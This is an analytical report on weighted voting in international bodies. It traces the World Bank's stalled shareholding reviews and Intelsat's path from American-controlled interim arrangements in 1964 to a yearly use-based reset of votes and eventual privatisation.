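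The directors could not agree on a recommendation, so they asked the governors. Of the 25 constituencies, eleven with 50.8 percent of the votes wanted to end the review without any adjustment. Six, with 21.7 percent, wanted more work on the options, and the other eight, with 27.5 percent, took neither position. Opponents of an adjustment pointed to the pandemic and to the 2018 increase, which members had only begun to pay for. Supporters replied that the gaps were unlikely to close by themselves and would be harder to deal with later.

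The six constituencies were far short of the 75 percent they needed for new shares. The directors had also considered the much smaller step of distributing 8,066 unallocated shares, which required only a simple majority. But even with the support of all eight uncommitted constituencies, the six would have had 49.2 percent. Even if China had received all of these shares, its portion of the capital would have grown by less than 0.3 percentage points.

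The timing argument returned in 2025, when some shareholders again saw no case for an adjustment. The *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025) of the Development Committee, a committee of ministers that advises the governors of the Bank and the IMF, reports that members had still bought only 86.67 percent of the IBRD shares from 2018 that September.

Neither new shares nor more basic votes had enough support in the 2025 review, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), dated 10 April. The number of underrepresented countries had risen to 45, with 47.5 percent of the capital. Bank staff had presented 17 simulations: ten with new shares, six with unallocated shares and one with more basic votes. Most protected the smallest poor countries from dilution, and several gave extra shares to underrepresented developing countries.

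The simulation on basic votes would have raised them from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total by giving every member the same number of additional votes, which would have helped small countries most. The American voting share would have fallen to about 15.5 percent and China's to about 5.6. The United States would not lose its veto over amendments until basic votes reached nearly 11 percent of the total, so protecting the veto was not a strong reason to oppose this proposal. The Development Committee does not say who opposed it. With an 85 percent majority required, the United States alone or several medium-sized shareholders together could have blocked it.

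The directors did agree on measures that do not change countries' votes. They will create a working group on low-income countries, which have only 2 percent of IBRD votes, and give permanent research analysts to directors who represent 20 or more countries. The committee promised to update the governors on the unallocated shares, these measures and preparations for the next review, in 2030, before the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026.

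### Measuring misalignment without correcting it

The Dynamic Formula produces calculated shares every year, but the calculation alone does not change any member's votes. The World Bank said in 2016 that the formula was an input to a realignment and would not determine its outcome. Members still have to decide whether to adjust shareholdings, how many shares to issue and who may buy them. The issue then needs 75 percent of the votes, enough overrepresented members must give up their right to buy, and underrepresented members must find the money to buy their shares.

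Each member can also use the formula to calculate what it would lose. In 2026 the countries that would be diluted held 52.5 percent of the capital, about twice what they needed to block new shares. The underrepresented countries are also divided. In 2020 the largest of them was the United States, which would have gained from the formula but, according to Vestergaard and Wade, was determined not to let China gain more than marginally. The other underrepresented countries together held just under 30 percent.

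The formula still has some value because members no longer have to argue in each review about how to measure economic weight, as they do at the IMF, and because the figures make it harder to deny that China is underrepresented. But a member can accept the figures and say that this is the wrong time to act on them, and in both reviews since 2018 enough members have said so to prevent action.

Vestergaard and Wade propose requiring that, by the 2030 review, no member's actual share differ from its calculated share by more than 20 percent. On the 2020 figures, China would have needed at least 9.6 percent of the capital. In return, large shareholders would have to contribute to IDA in proportion to their shares, which might make the proposal more attractive to an American government that wants China to pay more.

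Their plan would also remove from the Articles members' right to buy new shares in proportion to their existing holdings. They call this essential, but it is the hardest part to achieve because the World Bank's rules require every member to accept such an amendment. Palau, which has about 0.001 percent of the capital, could block it.

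## Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964

Intelsat's founders wrote voting rules that they expected to replace within about five years. The United States got firm control of the satellite system while it was being built, and the other members got a promise that they could renegotiate the arrangement from 1969.

### Why the United States shared its lead

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites, and it had the money to go ahead alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) notes that the American company in charge of the project raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any partner had signed.

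The American decision to share a global satellite system goes back to April 1961, when the Soviet Union put the first man into space. President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and Vice President Johnson's report recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The Americans were behind in the race overall but ahead in communications satellites. They hoped that a system open to everyone would win them friends in poor countries, and imposing one on the world would have been bad propaganda.

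The likely alternative was a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, planned a network of medium-altitude satellites. Because these satellites move across the sky, global coverage requires many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Simsarian's *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) explains the other option, a satellite about 22,300 miles up that keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Three such satellites can cover nearly everything except the polar regions. AT&T had little reason to pay for global coverage, because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

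The United States also needed other countries' cooperation. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let someone else build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote.

The United States could have rented channels to its partners instead of giving them votes. According to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a February meeting with European governments in Rome, renting would be simpler and would "retain maximum managerial control in the United States". But Britain had signalled that it would invest, and other European governments were again interested in doing the same. The United States had committed itself to a shared system for its own reasons and without consulting anyone, but it had to bargain over the votes.

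### Comsat as manager and largest voter

The American member was a company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Congress provided for it in a 1962 law, and COMSAT (1978) dates its formation to 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph companies took half of its shares and the general public took the other half. Each group had six of the fifteen directors, and the President appointed the remaining three.

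The treaty also made Comsat the manager of the whole system. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), Comsat drafted the yearly programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, placed the contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. The members paid their contributions to Comsat. A committee of members' representatives supervised Comsat and had to approve any contract above $500,000.

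Comsat, as manager, could therefore recommend a satellite, a budget and a contractor, and then vote for all three as the largest member. The committee also decided how much to pay Comsat for managing. The treaty listed all four matters among the decisions that Comsat could not carry alone.

Comsat was a private company, but the American government had a say in how it voted. A secret memo in the National Archives discusses what voting instructions to give it on a European proposal for regional satellites. But in the negotiations of early 1964, the government found Comsat hard to steer. Comsat wanted to deal with each European country separately. The Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and they got a joint negotiation. In a memo that March, since published by the US State Department, the department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, worried that if the department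 pressed Comsat, it would be blamed for the outcome, and that most of Congress wanted it involved as little as possible.

### The shares in the annex

The treaty's annex lists the founding members' investment shares, which also set their votes. The treaty calls these shares "quotas", but they are unrelated to IMF quotas.

| Member | Investment share and votes, percent |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
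| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 |

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent, which must be an error. The annex gives 61.0 percent, as does Simsarian's list of all nineteen shares, and with that figure the shares add up to exactly 100. Forethought also says that the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent after newcomers had taken the 17 percent that the treaty allowed them. This supports the higher figure, since 61.0 percent would have fallen to 50.6 percent, while 60.1 percent would have fallen to 49.9 percent, less than a majority.

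The negotiators derived the shares from forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because it included calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Soviet officials, who discussed the plan with the Americans in Geneva that June, objected that a majority based on telephone calls took little account of television.

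The forecasts no longer mattered once the treaty was signed, because the treaty had no procedure for adjusting shares to members' actual use of the satellites. A member's share could change if others joined or left, or if some members declined to pay costs above the original estimate of $200 million and others paid in their place. But a member whose traffic grew quickly had to wait until the renegotiation for its share to reflect that growth.

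Weighted voting suited the Europeans as well as the Americans. Slotten (2015) says in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that Western Europe gained more from it than most of the world did, and that Britain explicitly took the IMF as a model. The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

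### Which allies could block

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity, and according to Forethought it usually succeeded. If it failed, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast. The United States could decide these alone, provided that enough other members attended, because a meeting needed representatives with at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member had, or 69.5 in all.

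Fourteen kinds of decision needed a special majority, including those on the satellites, budgets, large contracts, Comsat's pay, launches, charges for using the system, extra contributions and new members' shares. Supporters of such a decision needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's votes. The United States, the largest member, had 61, so they needed at least 73.5. The other eighteen members had only 39 points between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, although the rule did not name it.

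The United States needed 12.5 of those 39 points, so its opponents needed more than 26.5 to block a decision. The fifteen European members together had 30.5 points, 4 above that threshold, and could block if they stayed united. If only Italy voted with the United States, the rest could still block. If Switzerland did so too, the United States would have enough votes, assuming that Canada, Australia and Japan supported it. Britain, France or West Germany could each prevent a block alone by voting with the United States. These three together had only 20.6 points, so they also needed the votes of smaller European countries to block.

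A member needed at least 1.5 percent to have its own representative on the committee. The ten smaller European members were all below that and had to form groups to be represented. Uncast votes counted against a proposal on the list, as they do for special majorities at the IMF.

For some decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within sixty days. Opponents then needed more than 30.5 points to block the decision, and the Europeans had exactly 30.5. Voting together, they could delay it for those sixty days but could not block it unless Canada, Australia or Japan joined them.

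These numbers look deliberate. The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, and together the three had exactly 8.5 points. Britain, the largest ally, had 8.4, so it could not supply the missing votes alone.

The sixty-day rule applied only to choosing, paying for and launching the satellites needed for the first global system, where a deadlock would have hurt the United States most. The Europeans could keep blocking decisions on charges, extra contributions, Comsat's pay and newcomers' shares as long as they had the votes.

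### What newcomers would do to the balance

When a country joined, every existing member's share shrank in the same proportion, until newcomers together held the maximum of 17 percent. The next table compares the starting position with the position at that maximum, assuming nothing else changed.

| | At the start | Newcomers at 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Original European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
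| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed to block a listed decision | more than 26.5 | more than 36.9 |
| Needed to block after sixty days | more than 30.5 | more than 40.9 |

As new members diluted its share, the United States would have found it easier to assemble special majorities. It always needed 12.5 points from other members, but those members would have held 49 points once newcomers reached their maximum share, compared with 39 at the start. Unlike the IMF's fixed 85 percent, Intelsat's threshold fell along with the American share. The other members could have passed a decision requiring a special majority against American opposition only if the American share had dropped to 43.75 percent, and newcomers alone could not push it below 50.6 percent.

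The original European members stood to lose their blocking minority quite early. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, the United States could get the 12.5 points it needed from other members from them and from Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European votes. But it would have needed all of them to agree, so the Europeans could still block a decision if one sizeable partner joined them.

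Newcomers' shares were on the list of important decisions, so at first the Europeans could also block shares that would dilute their own. Using that power would have been awkward, because the treaty promised a system open to all states. The Soviet officials in Geneva feared that the committee might impose harsh terms on latecomers, and Chayes replied that this would violate both the agreements and American law.

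### Early control for a later renegotiation

In its paper for the Rome meeting, the State Department advised the delegation to make the most of American bargaining power, which "may well be at its peak during the early years", when the United States would have a monopoly on both the rockets and the communications technology. The department expected the Europeans to press for assurances about the permanent organisation, and thought they might make these a condition of letting Comsat manage the interim one.

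This is direct evidence of what the Americans expected, but only indirect evidence about the Europeans. Forethought concludes that all parties thought the American lead would shrink, and the Europeans behaved as if they expected this. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, realised their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best deal they could get. Accepting poor terms for a few years made sense if they expected to be stronger later.

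The Americans mainly feared delay. Telephone companies planned to lay much more transatlantic cable by 1966, which could have made satellites unprofitable, and a long negotiation might have led to several competing systems. The Americans cared most about the committee's early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. Intelsat adopted the high-altitude type that the American government wanted, and a later loss of American votes could not easily reverse that choice. The Europeans feared a permanent American monopoly. French officials insisted that the matter went beyond telecommunications and involved strong national interests.

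The treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the report. The members would then try to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion", so Comsat could not use its majority to leave out proposals it disliked. The permanent arrangements also had to let every member contribute to general policy.

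These clauses obliged the United States to negotiate, but not to make concessions. The interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it. If the conference failed, the United States would keep its majority and Comsat would go on managing the system. The treaty alone was therefore a rather weak guarantee for the Europeans.

The Europeans' stronger guarantee was that their bargaining position was expected to improve. Unlike in Fearon's commitment problem, the side that made the main promise, the United States, expected to be weaker when it fell due, so breaking it would be harder in 1969 than in 1964. Members could leave on three months' notice, and a system without European traffic and ground stations would have been neither global nor very profitable. But the threat to leave was limited, because a member that left still had to pay its debts and the treaty promised it no refund.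 It also could not easily launch its own satellites, since Europe had no suitable rocket and a 1965 American directive prohibited launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

The United States also needed protection, since the Europeans might use their future strength to demand far more than they had in 1964. The treaty required any permanent arrangement to protect members' investments and to keep to the aim of a single global system. It also had no expiry date, which weakened the promise to the Europeans but assured the Americans that they would not lose everything if the two sides failed to agree. Without that assurance, the United States would have had more reason to refuse to renegotiate.

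Both sides could therefore sign in 1964 without settling how much control the United States would eventually give up. In Geneva that June, American officials defended US dominance only for the early years. They told the Soviet delegation that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence then, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*.

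By October 1967 the United States was proposing to keep Comsat as manager, "at least for the present", and to add a weak yearly assembly of all members, according to the briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. One of the American negotiators later told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for its first six years, and that the central issue in the talks was whether and how to internationalise it. The permanent agreement eventually capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent and ended Comsat's role as manager.

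## Intelsat's renegotiation and its regular reset of voting shares

Intelsat's permanent agreement came into force in February 1973, three years later than the members had planned. Its new voting rule immediately ended the American veto. The agreement also tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites, so the American share could change every year without another negotiation.

### The conference of 1969 to 1971

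Intelsat's governing committee submitted its report on permanent arrangements in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The first session lasted less than four weeks and, according to Forethought, began with the agenda and the procedure for making decisions. A preparatory committee then met three times that year to reduce the number of competing proposals.

The United States still wanted Comsat as manager, a weak assembly, and a continued ban on regional satellite systems outside Intelsat. Comsat, whose role as manager was at stake, took part on the American side. COMSAT News (1969) lists Comsat vice-president John A. Johnson alongside State Department officials and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), apparently as delegates.

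The Europeans wanted international management, room for regional systems and more of the contracts. They seem to have negotiated as a bloc again, since *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a file of American papers, includes one on the consensus within CETS, the European conference on satellite communications. On 6 March 1969 the French delegation submitted a paper on "the problem of supply", included in *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). It covered contracts for satellites, research, launches and control stations, and one heading concerned the advantage certain members drew from them. France probably had the United States in mind. According to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history, Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first two series of satellites from one American company, Hughes Aircraft, and the third from another,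 TRW.

The case for a yearly reset of shares was mostly financial. Under the interim agreement, some members used more of the system than they owned and others used less, and the charges for using the satellites moved money between them. A paper in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that regular adjustments would stop the gap between use and ownership from growing and make these transfers much smaller. Because votes went with ownership, the adjustments would also shift voting power, but a delegation could support them on accounting grounds alone, which probably made them easier to accept.

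The deadlock eased at the second session, in February and March 1970, when Japan and Australia submitted a compromise. Both were well placed to mediate because they had been the counterweights to Europe in the 1964 talks. A working group spent the rest of 1970 drafting an agreement based on their proposal. The last session opened on 14 April 1971, and amending anything still unresolved required a two-thirds majority. The delegates agreed on the text in May, and it opened for signature on 20 August.

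The final text contains a fairly clear bargain, whoever proposed each part. Comsat kept most of the technical work for six more years and then lost its guaranteed role. The United States kept a large vote but not a veto. The treaty still referred to a single global system, but members could build others after consulting Intelsat.

The agreement could enter into force only after two thirds of the states in the interim agreement had joined, and those states had to hold two thirds of the interim shares. The United States held more than half of those shares, so it could have kept its majority and Comsat's job by not joining. It joined, but the agreement still nearly failed. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, it could not enter into force after 20 February 1973, eighteen months after it opened for signature. It also could not take effect until sixty days after the last required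 approval, which arrived on 14 December 1972, apparently from Jamaica. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, eight days before the limit.

### How the yearly reset worked

The Operating Agreement that accompanied the treaty, of which INTELSAT (2021) is a later copy, based members' investment shares on their use of the satellites. On 1 March each year, Intelsat divided the charges each member owed for the previous six months by the number of days for which the member owed them. Each member's new investment share was its daily figure as a percentage of the total for all members.

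If one member owed $9 million for 180 days and another owed $5 million for its first 100 days, both would get the same share, because each owed $50,000 a day. Intelsat did not count fewer than 90 days of use, and no member's share could fall below 0.05 percent. Intelsat also recalculated shares when a member joined or left.

A member whose share was about to rise could ask for a smaller increase, or none, but only if other members agreed to take up the difference. A member whose use had fallen had no right to keep its old share and could only volunteer to take up any increase that growing members declined.

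The reset also changed members' ownership of the system, so those whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen. Intelsat valued its assets at their original cost minus depreciation and debts, corrected for any shortfall or excess in past payments to its investors. A member paid or received this value multiplied by the change in its share. The following example uses a value of $300 million.

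| Member | Old share | New share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 27% | receives $9 million |
| Y | 10% | 12% | pays $6 million |
| Z | 5% | 6% | pays $3 million |

X loses votes and gets its capital back. It also gives up future income from that capital, but it could expect to earn roughly as much elsewhere, because the Operating Agreement required a return on members' capital as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, with an allowance for risk. A large share brought influence and some prestige, but was not designed to bring unusual profits.

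A member's votes followed its investment share, with two qualifications. First, new shares applied to voting only from the next annual meeting of the members, which left time to rearrange seats on the Board. Second, only some kinds of use counted toward votes, mainly international traffic and domestic traffic across the sea or across other countries. Around 1980, according to COMSAT Magazine, the Board approved in principle Mexico's request to lease six transponders (a satellite's relay channels) for domestic services. Such a lease would normally have raised Mexico's investment share but not its votes. A member therefore could not gain control of the international system by moving its domestic telephone network onto the satellites.

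### Why no member could block the Board alone

Weighted voting applied in the Board of Governors, which decided on satellites, budgets, contracts and charges. Larger members had their own governors, and smaller ones could combine to share one. Any five small members from the same region could also claim a governor, however little they had invested, up to a total of five such governors. The treaty's target was about twenty other governors, so a full Board could have around 25.

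No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. If a member's use entitled it to more, the excess was divided equally among the other governors. On a Board of 24, a member with 46 percent would have lost 6 percentage points, and each of the other 23 governors would have gained 0.26. This would have made little difference to a governor with 10 percent, but would have increased the vote of one with 0.5 percent by about half. The cap did not reduce the large member's investment, so it would still have supplied 46 percent of the capital while casting 40 percent of the votes.

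The Board had to seek unanimity first. If it failed, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, and they had at least two thirds of all votes; or
- all governors but three voted for it, whatever their votes.

Opponents therefore normally needed both more than a third of the votes and at least four governors to stop a decision. The next table applies this rule to a Board of 24 on which the United States has 40 percent, the next two governors have 10 and 6 percent, and the three smallest have 1 percent each.

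| Who does not support the proposal | Their votes | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 23 governors, 60% | Passes |
| United States and the next two | 56% | 21 governors, 44% | Passes |
| United States and the three smallest | 43% | 20 governors, 57% | Fails |
| The three smallest and the governor with 10 percent | 13% | 20 governors, 87% | Passes |

In the second row, three governors with most of the votes lose to 21 with a minority. This could not have happened under the interim agreement. The quorum rule had a similar exception, so the largest members could not stop the Board from acting by staying away either.

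The four-governor requirement dealt with the opposite danger, that two or three large members might run the organisation between them. Three governors could not pass anything on their own, even with 70 percent of the votes.

While the United States had more than a third of the votes, it could still block a proposal fairly easily, because it needed only three other governors, and these could be the ones with the fewest votes. They didn't have to vote against the proposal, since only votes in favour counted. At 40 percent, the United States had something close to a veto, but it had to find partners each time. Once its share fell below a third, its partners also needed enough votes to bring the total above a third. With 19 percent, for example, it needed at least three other governors with more than 14.3 percent between them.

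The United States' loss of power to pass decisions was at least as large, because it could no longer carry even ordinary matters alone. Every substantive decision now required one of the two broad majorities, so even with 40 percent of the votes, the United States needed three partners that together held another 26.7 percent.

The United States could not protect its position by blocking treaty amendments alone. An amendment needed approval either from two thirds of the member states, holding two thirds of the investment shares, or from 85 percent of the member states regardless of investment. Unlike the IMF's 85 percent rule, which counts votes, this second threshold counted states. In 1983, when Intelsat had 109 members, any 93 of them could have ratified an amendment over American opposition, and the United States would have had to accept it or leave.

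The same two alternatives applied to the Operating Agreement, which contains the formula for the shares. The members amended it in April 1995. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 544 de 1999* (1999) shows that they changed the paragraphs on the minimum share and on declining an increase, but kept the principle of basing shares on use.

### The American share from 1964 to the 1990s

The following table gives the American investment share, which also set American votes except where the cap applied.

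| Date | American share |
|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0% |
| 1964 to February 1973 | at least 50.6%, the floor in the interim agreement |
| From February 1973 | set by use, with votes capped at 40% |
| 1996 | 19% |

The last figure comes from GAO (1996), Congress's auditing office, which adds that Comsat still had the largest single share. These dates show the start and end of the decline better than its course. The United States lost 42 percentage points in 32 years. New members could account for at most 10.4 of those points under the interim agreement, so the United States must have lost more than 31 after members started setting shares by use, including any drop at the first calculation in 1973.

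The American share could also go up. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%*, an undated report probably from the 1990s, describes an increase of about two percentage points from the previous year. The increase was based on usage, and no other member had to approve it.

The American share of use could fall without the United States becoming weaker, if telephone traffic grew faster elsewhere or American companies sent more of theirs by cable. In the later 1980s AT&T was directly or indirectly involved in about 40 percent of Intelsat's full-time voice circuits, which brought in almost a third of Intelsat's revenue. AT&T also used undersea cables, and it had sold its shares in Comsat in 1973, according to COMSAT's fifteenth-anniversary history. Its choice between cable and satellite could therefore change the American voting share, although AT&T had no vote in Intelsat.

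Comsat's own prices may also have reduced the United States' share of the votes. American telephone companies bought their Intelsat capacity through Comsat, which added a mark-up. *Alpha Lyracom Intelsat and Comsat* (1991), a file of papers on a private satellite company's dispute with the two, lists monthly rates for a voice circuit of $390 from Intelsat and $610 from Comsat, a difference of 56 percent. The mark-up on data and video was about 40 percent. If these prices pushed traffic onto cables, Comsat was earning more on each circuit while reducing its voting weight on the Board. The rates come from a file on a dispute, but they are specific enough to be useful.

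### What stayed in American hands

The United States lost votes faster than it lost control of Intelsat's daily work. After February 1973 Comsat carried on as manager until the Board could make new arrangements. The treaty then guaranteed Comsat a contract for technical and operational services until February 1979, with all its costs reimbursed plus a fixed fee. Comsat could still negotiate and place contracts for Intelsat, although the Board had to approve the large ones.

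During these years, Intelsat's new Secretary General represented Intelsat legally and ran whatever Comsat did not. He could attend Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them, and the treaty expressly forbade him to supervise Comsat or to come between it and the Board. Only the Director General, who was due to take over by the end of 1976, would have authority over Comsat's work.

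Even after 1979 the Director General had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, and Comsat could compete for it. But Comsat no longer had a guaranteed contract, and the Board, where the United States could not block decisions alone, controlled the policy. Comsat did lose its role as Intelsat's manager, but only after about fifteen years. The slow transfer probably helped secure American agreement, and it also had a practical justification, since no other organisation had run a global satellite system.

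Satellite contracts were harder to redistribute by voting. The treaty required Intelsat to hold open international tenders and award each contract to the bid with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If several bids were equally good, Intelsat had to choose the one that would encourage worldwide competition. European companies therefore had a right to compete but were not guaranteed any of the work, and American companies started with much more experience.

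European suppliers did better once Europe had a rocket to sell. COMSAT Magazine reported around 1980 that Intelsat's fifth series of satellites would fly on both the American Atlas-Centaur and the new European Ariane. The Operating Agreement excluded the cost of developing rockets from Intelsat's budget, so the Europeans had paid for Ariane themselves. More votes on the Board may have helped Ariane win orders, but those votes would have been of little use in the launch market without the rocket.

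Poor countries gained most in the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those present and voting. The treaty called the Assembly Intelsat's "principal organ", but on general policy it could only express views and make recommendations. The Board had to give these "due and proper consideration" but did not have to follow them. The Assembly's firmer powers included approving amendments, confirming the Director General and adopting the management structure.

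Intelsat had another body, the Meeting of Signatories, for the companies and agencies that paid for the system. Forethought describes its voting as weighted by use, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote there as well. The Meeting set the general rules for charges, and the Board needed its approval to raise the ceiling on Intelsat's capital more than a tenth above the initial $500 million. The small members together could therefore stop a large expansion, though they would have paid very little of its cost. The Board still chose the satellites and the contractors.

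### Rival systems

A member had to consult the Assembly before setting up a separate satellite system for international traffic. The Assembly had six months to say whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would cause "significant economic harm". For a domestic system, the member consulted only the Board, and only on technical compatibility. Their findings were only recommendations, so a member could go ahead even if the finding was unfavourable. Military satellites were exempt.

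The Europeans had wanted this freedom and the United States had opposed it. Members soon used it, and Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and from regional organisations such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s. But the United States went furthest, by letting private companies compete with Intelsat on its most important routes.

In 1983 an American company, Orion, had an application before the FCC to serve the North Atlantic. John Roberts, a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, wrote about it the day before a cabinet council was due to settle the administration's position. He called the application "very controversial" and Orion's plan the "first breach" in Intelsat's profitable business (Roberts 1983, *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting*). In November 1984 President Reagan formally found that separate international systems were in the national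 interest, and the FCC began approving them the next year. At first they could not connect to the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main business.

The timing suggests that the United States cared less about Intelsat once it had less control over it, but this is hard to prove. American policy in the 1980s favoured competition in telecommunications generally, and private companies would probably have asked for licences even if Comsat had kept its majority. But a government with 61 percent of the votes would have had more reason to refuse them, because granting them would have damaged an organisation it ran.

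Fibre-optic cables did Intelsat at least as much harm. In the 1990s it lost ordinary telephone calls between fixed points to cables and turned to other services, particularly in regions the cables did not reach. The consultation rule covered only satellites, so it did not protect Intelsat from cables.

### Why members stayed, and why Intelsat became a company

Intelsat started with nineteen members. It had 74 by February 1970, when Yugoslavia joined with a share of 0.10 percent (COMSAT 1970), and passed a hundred in 1977. Hardly any members left. The treaty record that the United Nations published in 1981 lists one withdrawal, by the Republic of China on Taiwan in December 1976. The People's Republic joined the following August, so the withdrawal was almost certainly about who represented China.

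This doesn't show that flexible votes kept members in Intelsat. Most members had tiny shares that no reset would have changed much, and they joined because Intelsat offered a cheap connection to the rest of the world. Everyone paid the same charge for each type of service, and a country needed to invest only 0.05 percent of the capital.

The larger members, especially the Europeans, are a better test, because they had been the most dissatisfied in 1969 and had the money to build an alternative. They stayed in Intelsat but also built Eutelsat. The reset that kept votes fair made this easier, because it also made leaving gradually cheap. If a member moved traffic to its own satellites, its share fell the next March, and the other members bought out part of its capital. The interim agreement had not promised a refund to members that left.

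The reset probably prevented quarrels over shares. Members had spent more than two years negotiating the permanent agreement, and they kept its basic principle for almost three decades afterwards, while the largest member's share fell by more than half. This was partly because the shares came to matter less. In the early 1970s Intelsat carried nearly all international satellite communication, but by the 1990s it was one supplier among several, and a large customer that disliked its prices could go elsewhere without persuading the Board.

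Competition also divided the members. It forced Intelsat to cut its prices on busy routes, and because Intelsat could not charge members different rates, poor countries got the lower prices too. Forethought gives this as one reason rich countries lost interest in the arrangement. Another was the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less need to use satellites to win friends.

Intelsat's competitors also complained about access to national markets. GAO pointed out that Intelsat's owners were mostly government agencies or national telephone monopolies, which usually controlled or influenced access to their home markets. A private satellite company therefore had to ask for access from organisations that part-owned its main rival. Turning Intelsat into an ordinary company would at least weaken that connection.

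By the final push for privatisation, the American voting share was a poor measure of American power over Intelsat. In March 2000 the United States enacted the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's wider access to the American market depend on privatisation on terms that favoured competition. Comsat held about a fifth of the votes on the Board, too few to impose such a condition. The Act was not the only cause of privatisation, since the members had their own reasons for it, but few could ignore the threat of losing American customers.

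The members amended the treaty between 13 and 17 November 2000, according to the Estonian parliament's text of it, *Rahvusvahelist Satelliitsideorganisatsiooni INTELSAT käsitlev kokkulepe* (Riigikogu, 2006). In 2001 the satellites passed to a private company, and votes were no longer reset each year based on use.

The member states, which had once voted on Intelsat's budgets and satellites, kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to oversee the company's public obligations. They now had to ask an American regulator to act for them. In July 2006 ITSO petitioned the FCC to modify the company's satellite licences, arguing that the treaty obliged the United States to make Intelsat comply with its "core principles" (ITSO 2006).

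## Why Intelsat's voting shares moved faster than the others

From 1973, Intelsat recalculated its members' votes every year. The IMF and the World Bank review theirs every five years and often leave them unchanged.

| | IMF | World Bank (IBRD) | Intelsat from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the votes | Quotas, plus basic votes | Shares of capital, plus basic votes | Share of satellite use, with a cap of 40 percent |
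| How often they are reset | A review at least every five years, which may change nothing | A review every five years, which may change nothing | Every year |
| Who must agree | Members with 85 percent of all votes, and each member to its own new quota | Members with 75 percent of all votes, to issue new shares | Nobody |
| Can one member block the reset? | Yes, the United States | No, but any member can buy enough new shares to keep its percentage | No |
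| Must legislatures approve? | Yes, in the United States, if the American quota rises | Often, to pay for new shares | No |

The American voting share fell by about 1.4 percentage points a year at Intelsat between 1973 and 1996, but by only about 0.3 points a year at the IMF between its founding and 1999. Part of the difference comes from changes in satellite use and economic size rather than from the rules. American use of the satellites dropped from more than half of the total to about a fifth, while the American share of the world economy shrank far less. Even the IMF's own formula, applied in full, would take only 2.5 points from the United States.

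A fairer comparison is how far the shares lag behind what they are supposed to reflect. At Intelsat the lag was little more than a year. China has less than half of its calculated share at the IMF and about half at the World Bank.

### The automatic reset and the promised renegotiation

The simplest explanation is that Intelsat's members did not have to agree on each change. The 1971 Intelsat agreement lists the calculation of investment shares among the Secretary General's clerical duties, in the same item as sending members their bills. Under the earlier interim agreement, a member's traffic could grow for years without affecting its votes. Once the reset began, the American share followed use down to 19 percent. The organisation and most of its large members were the same before and after, so the new rule probably accounts for much of the change.

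The United States could have stopped the automatic reset of voting shares from taking effect by staying out of the permanent agreement, much as it can block a realignment at the IMF today. The reset explains why the shares moved so quickly after 1973, but not why the United States accepted it.

The rule tying voting shares to use was easier to accept because Intelsat already measured each member's use to charge for it, so members had no need to argue about purchasing power parity or trade openness. It also helped that a member whose share fell got some of its capital back.

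A member that loses voting share at the IMF receives no payment, and it also loses rank, which money can't easily replace. Lipscy quotes a New York Times report from July 1944, just after the Bretton Woods conference opened, according to which national prestige mattered much more in the contest over quotas than the amount of foreign exchange a country could obtain. Shares of satellite traffic probably never carried as much prestige.

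Intelsat's interim agreement also set a date for renegotiation, but the IMF and the World Bank have regular dates too, so this can't be the main difference. In all three bodies, the existing shares stayed in place if the members failed to agree.

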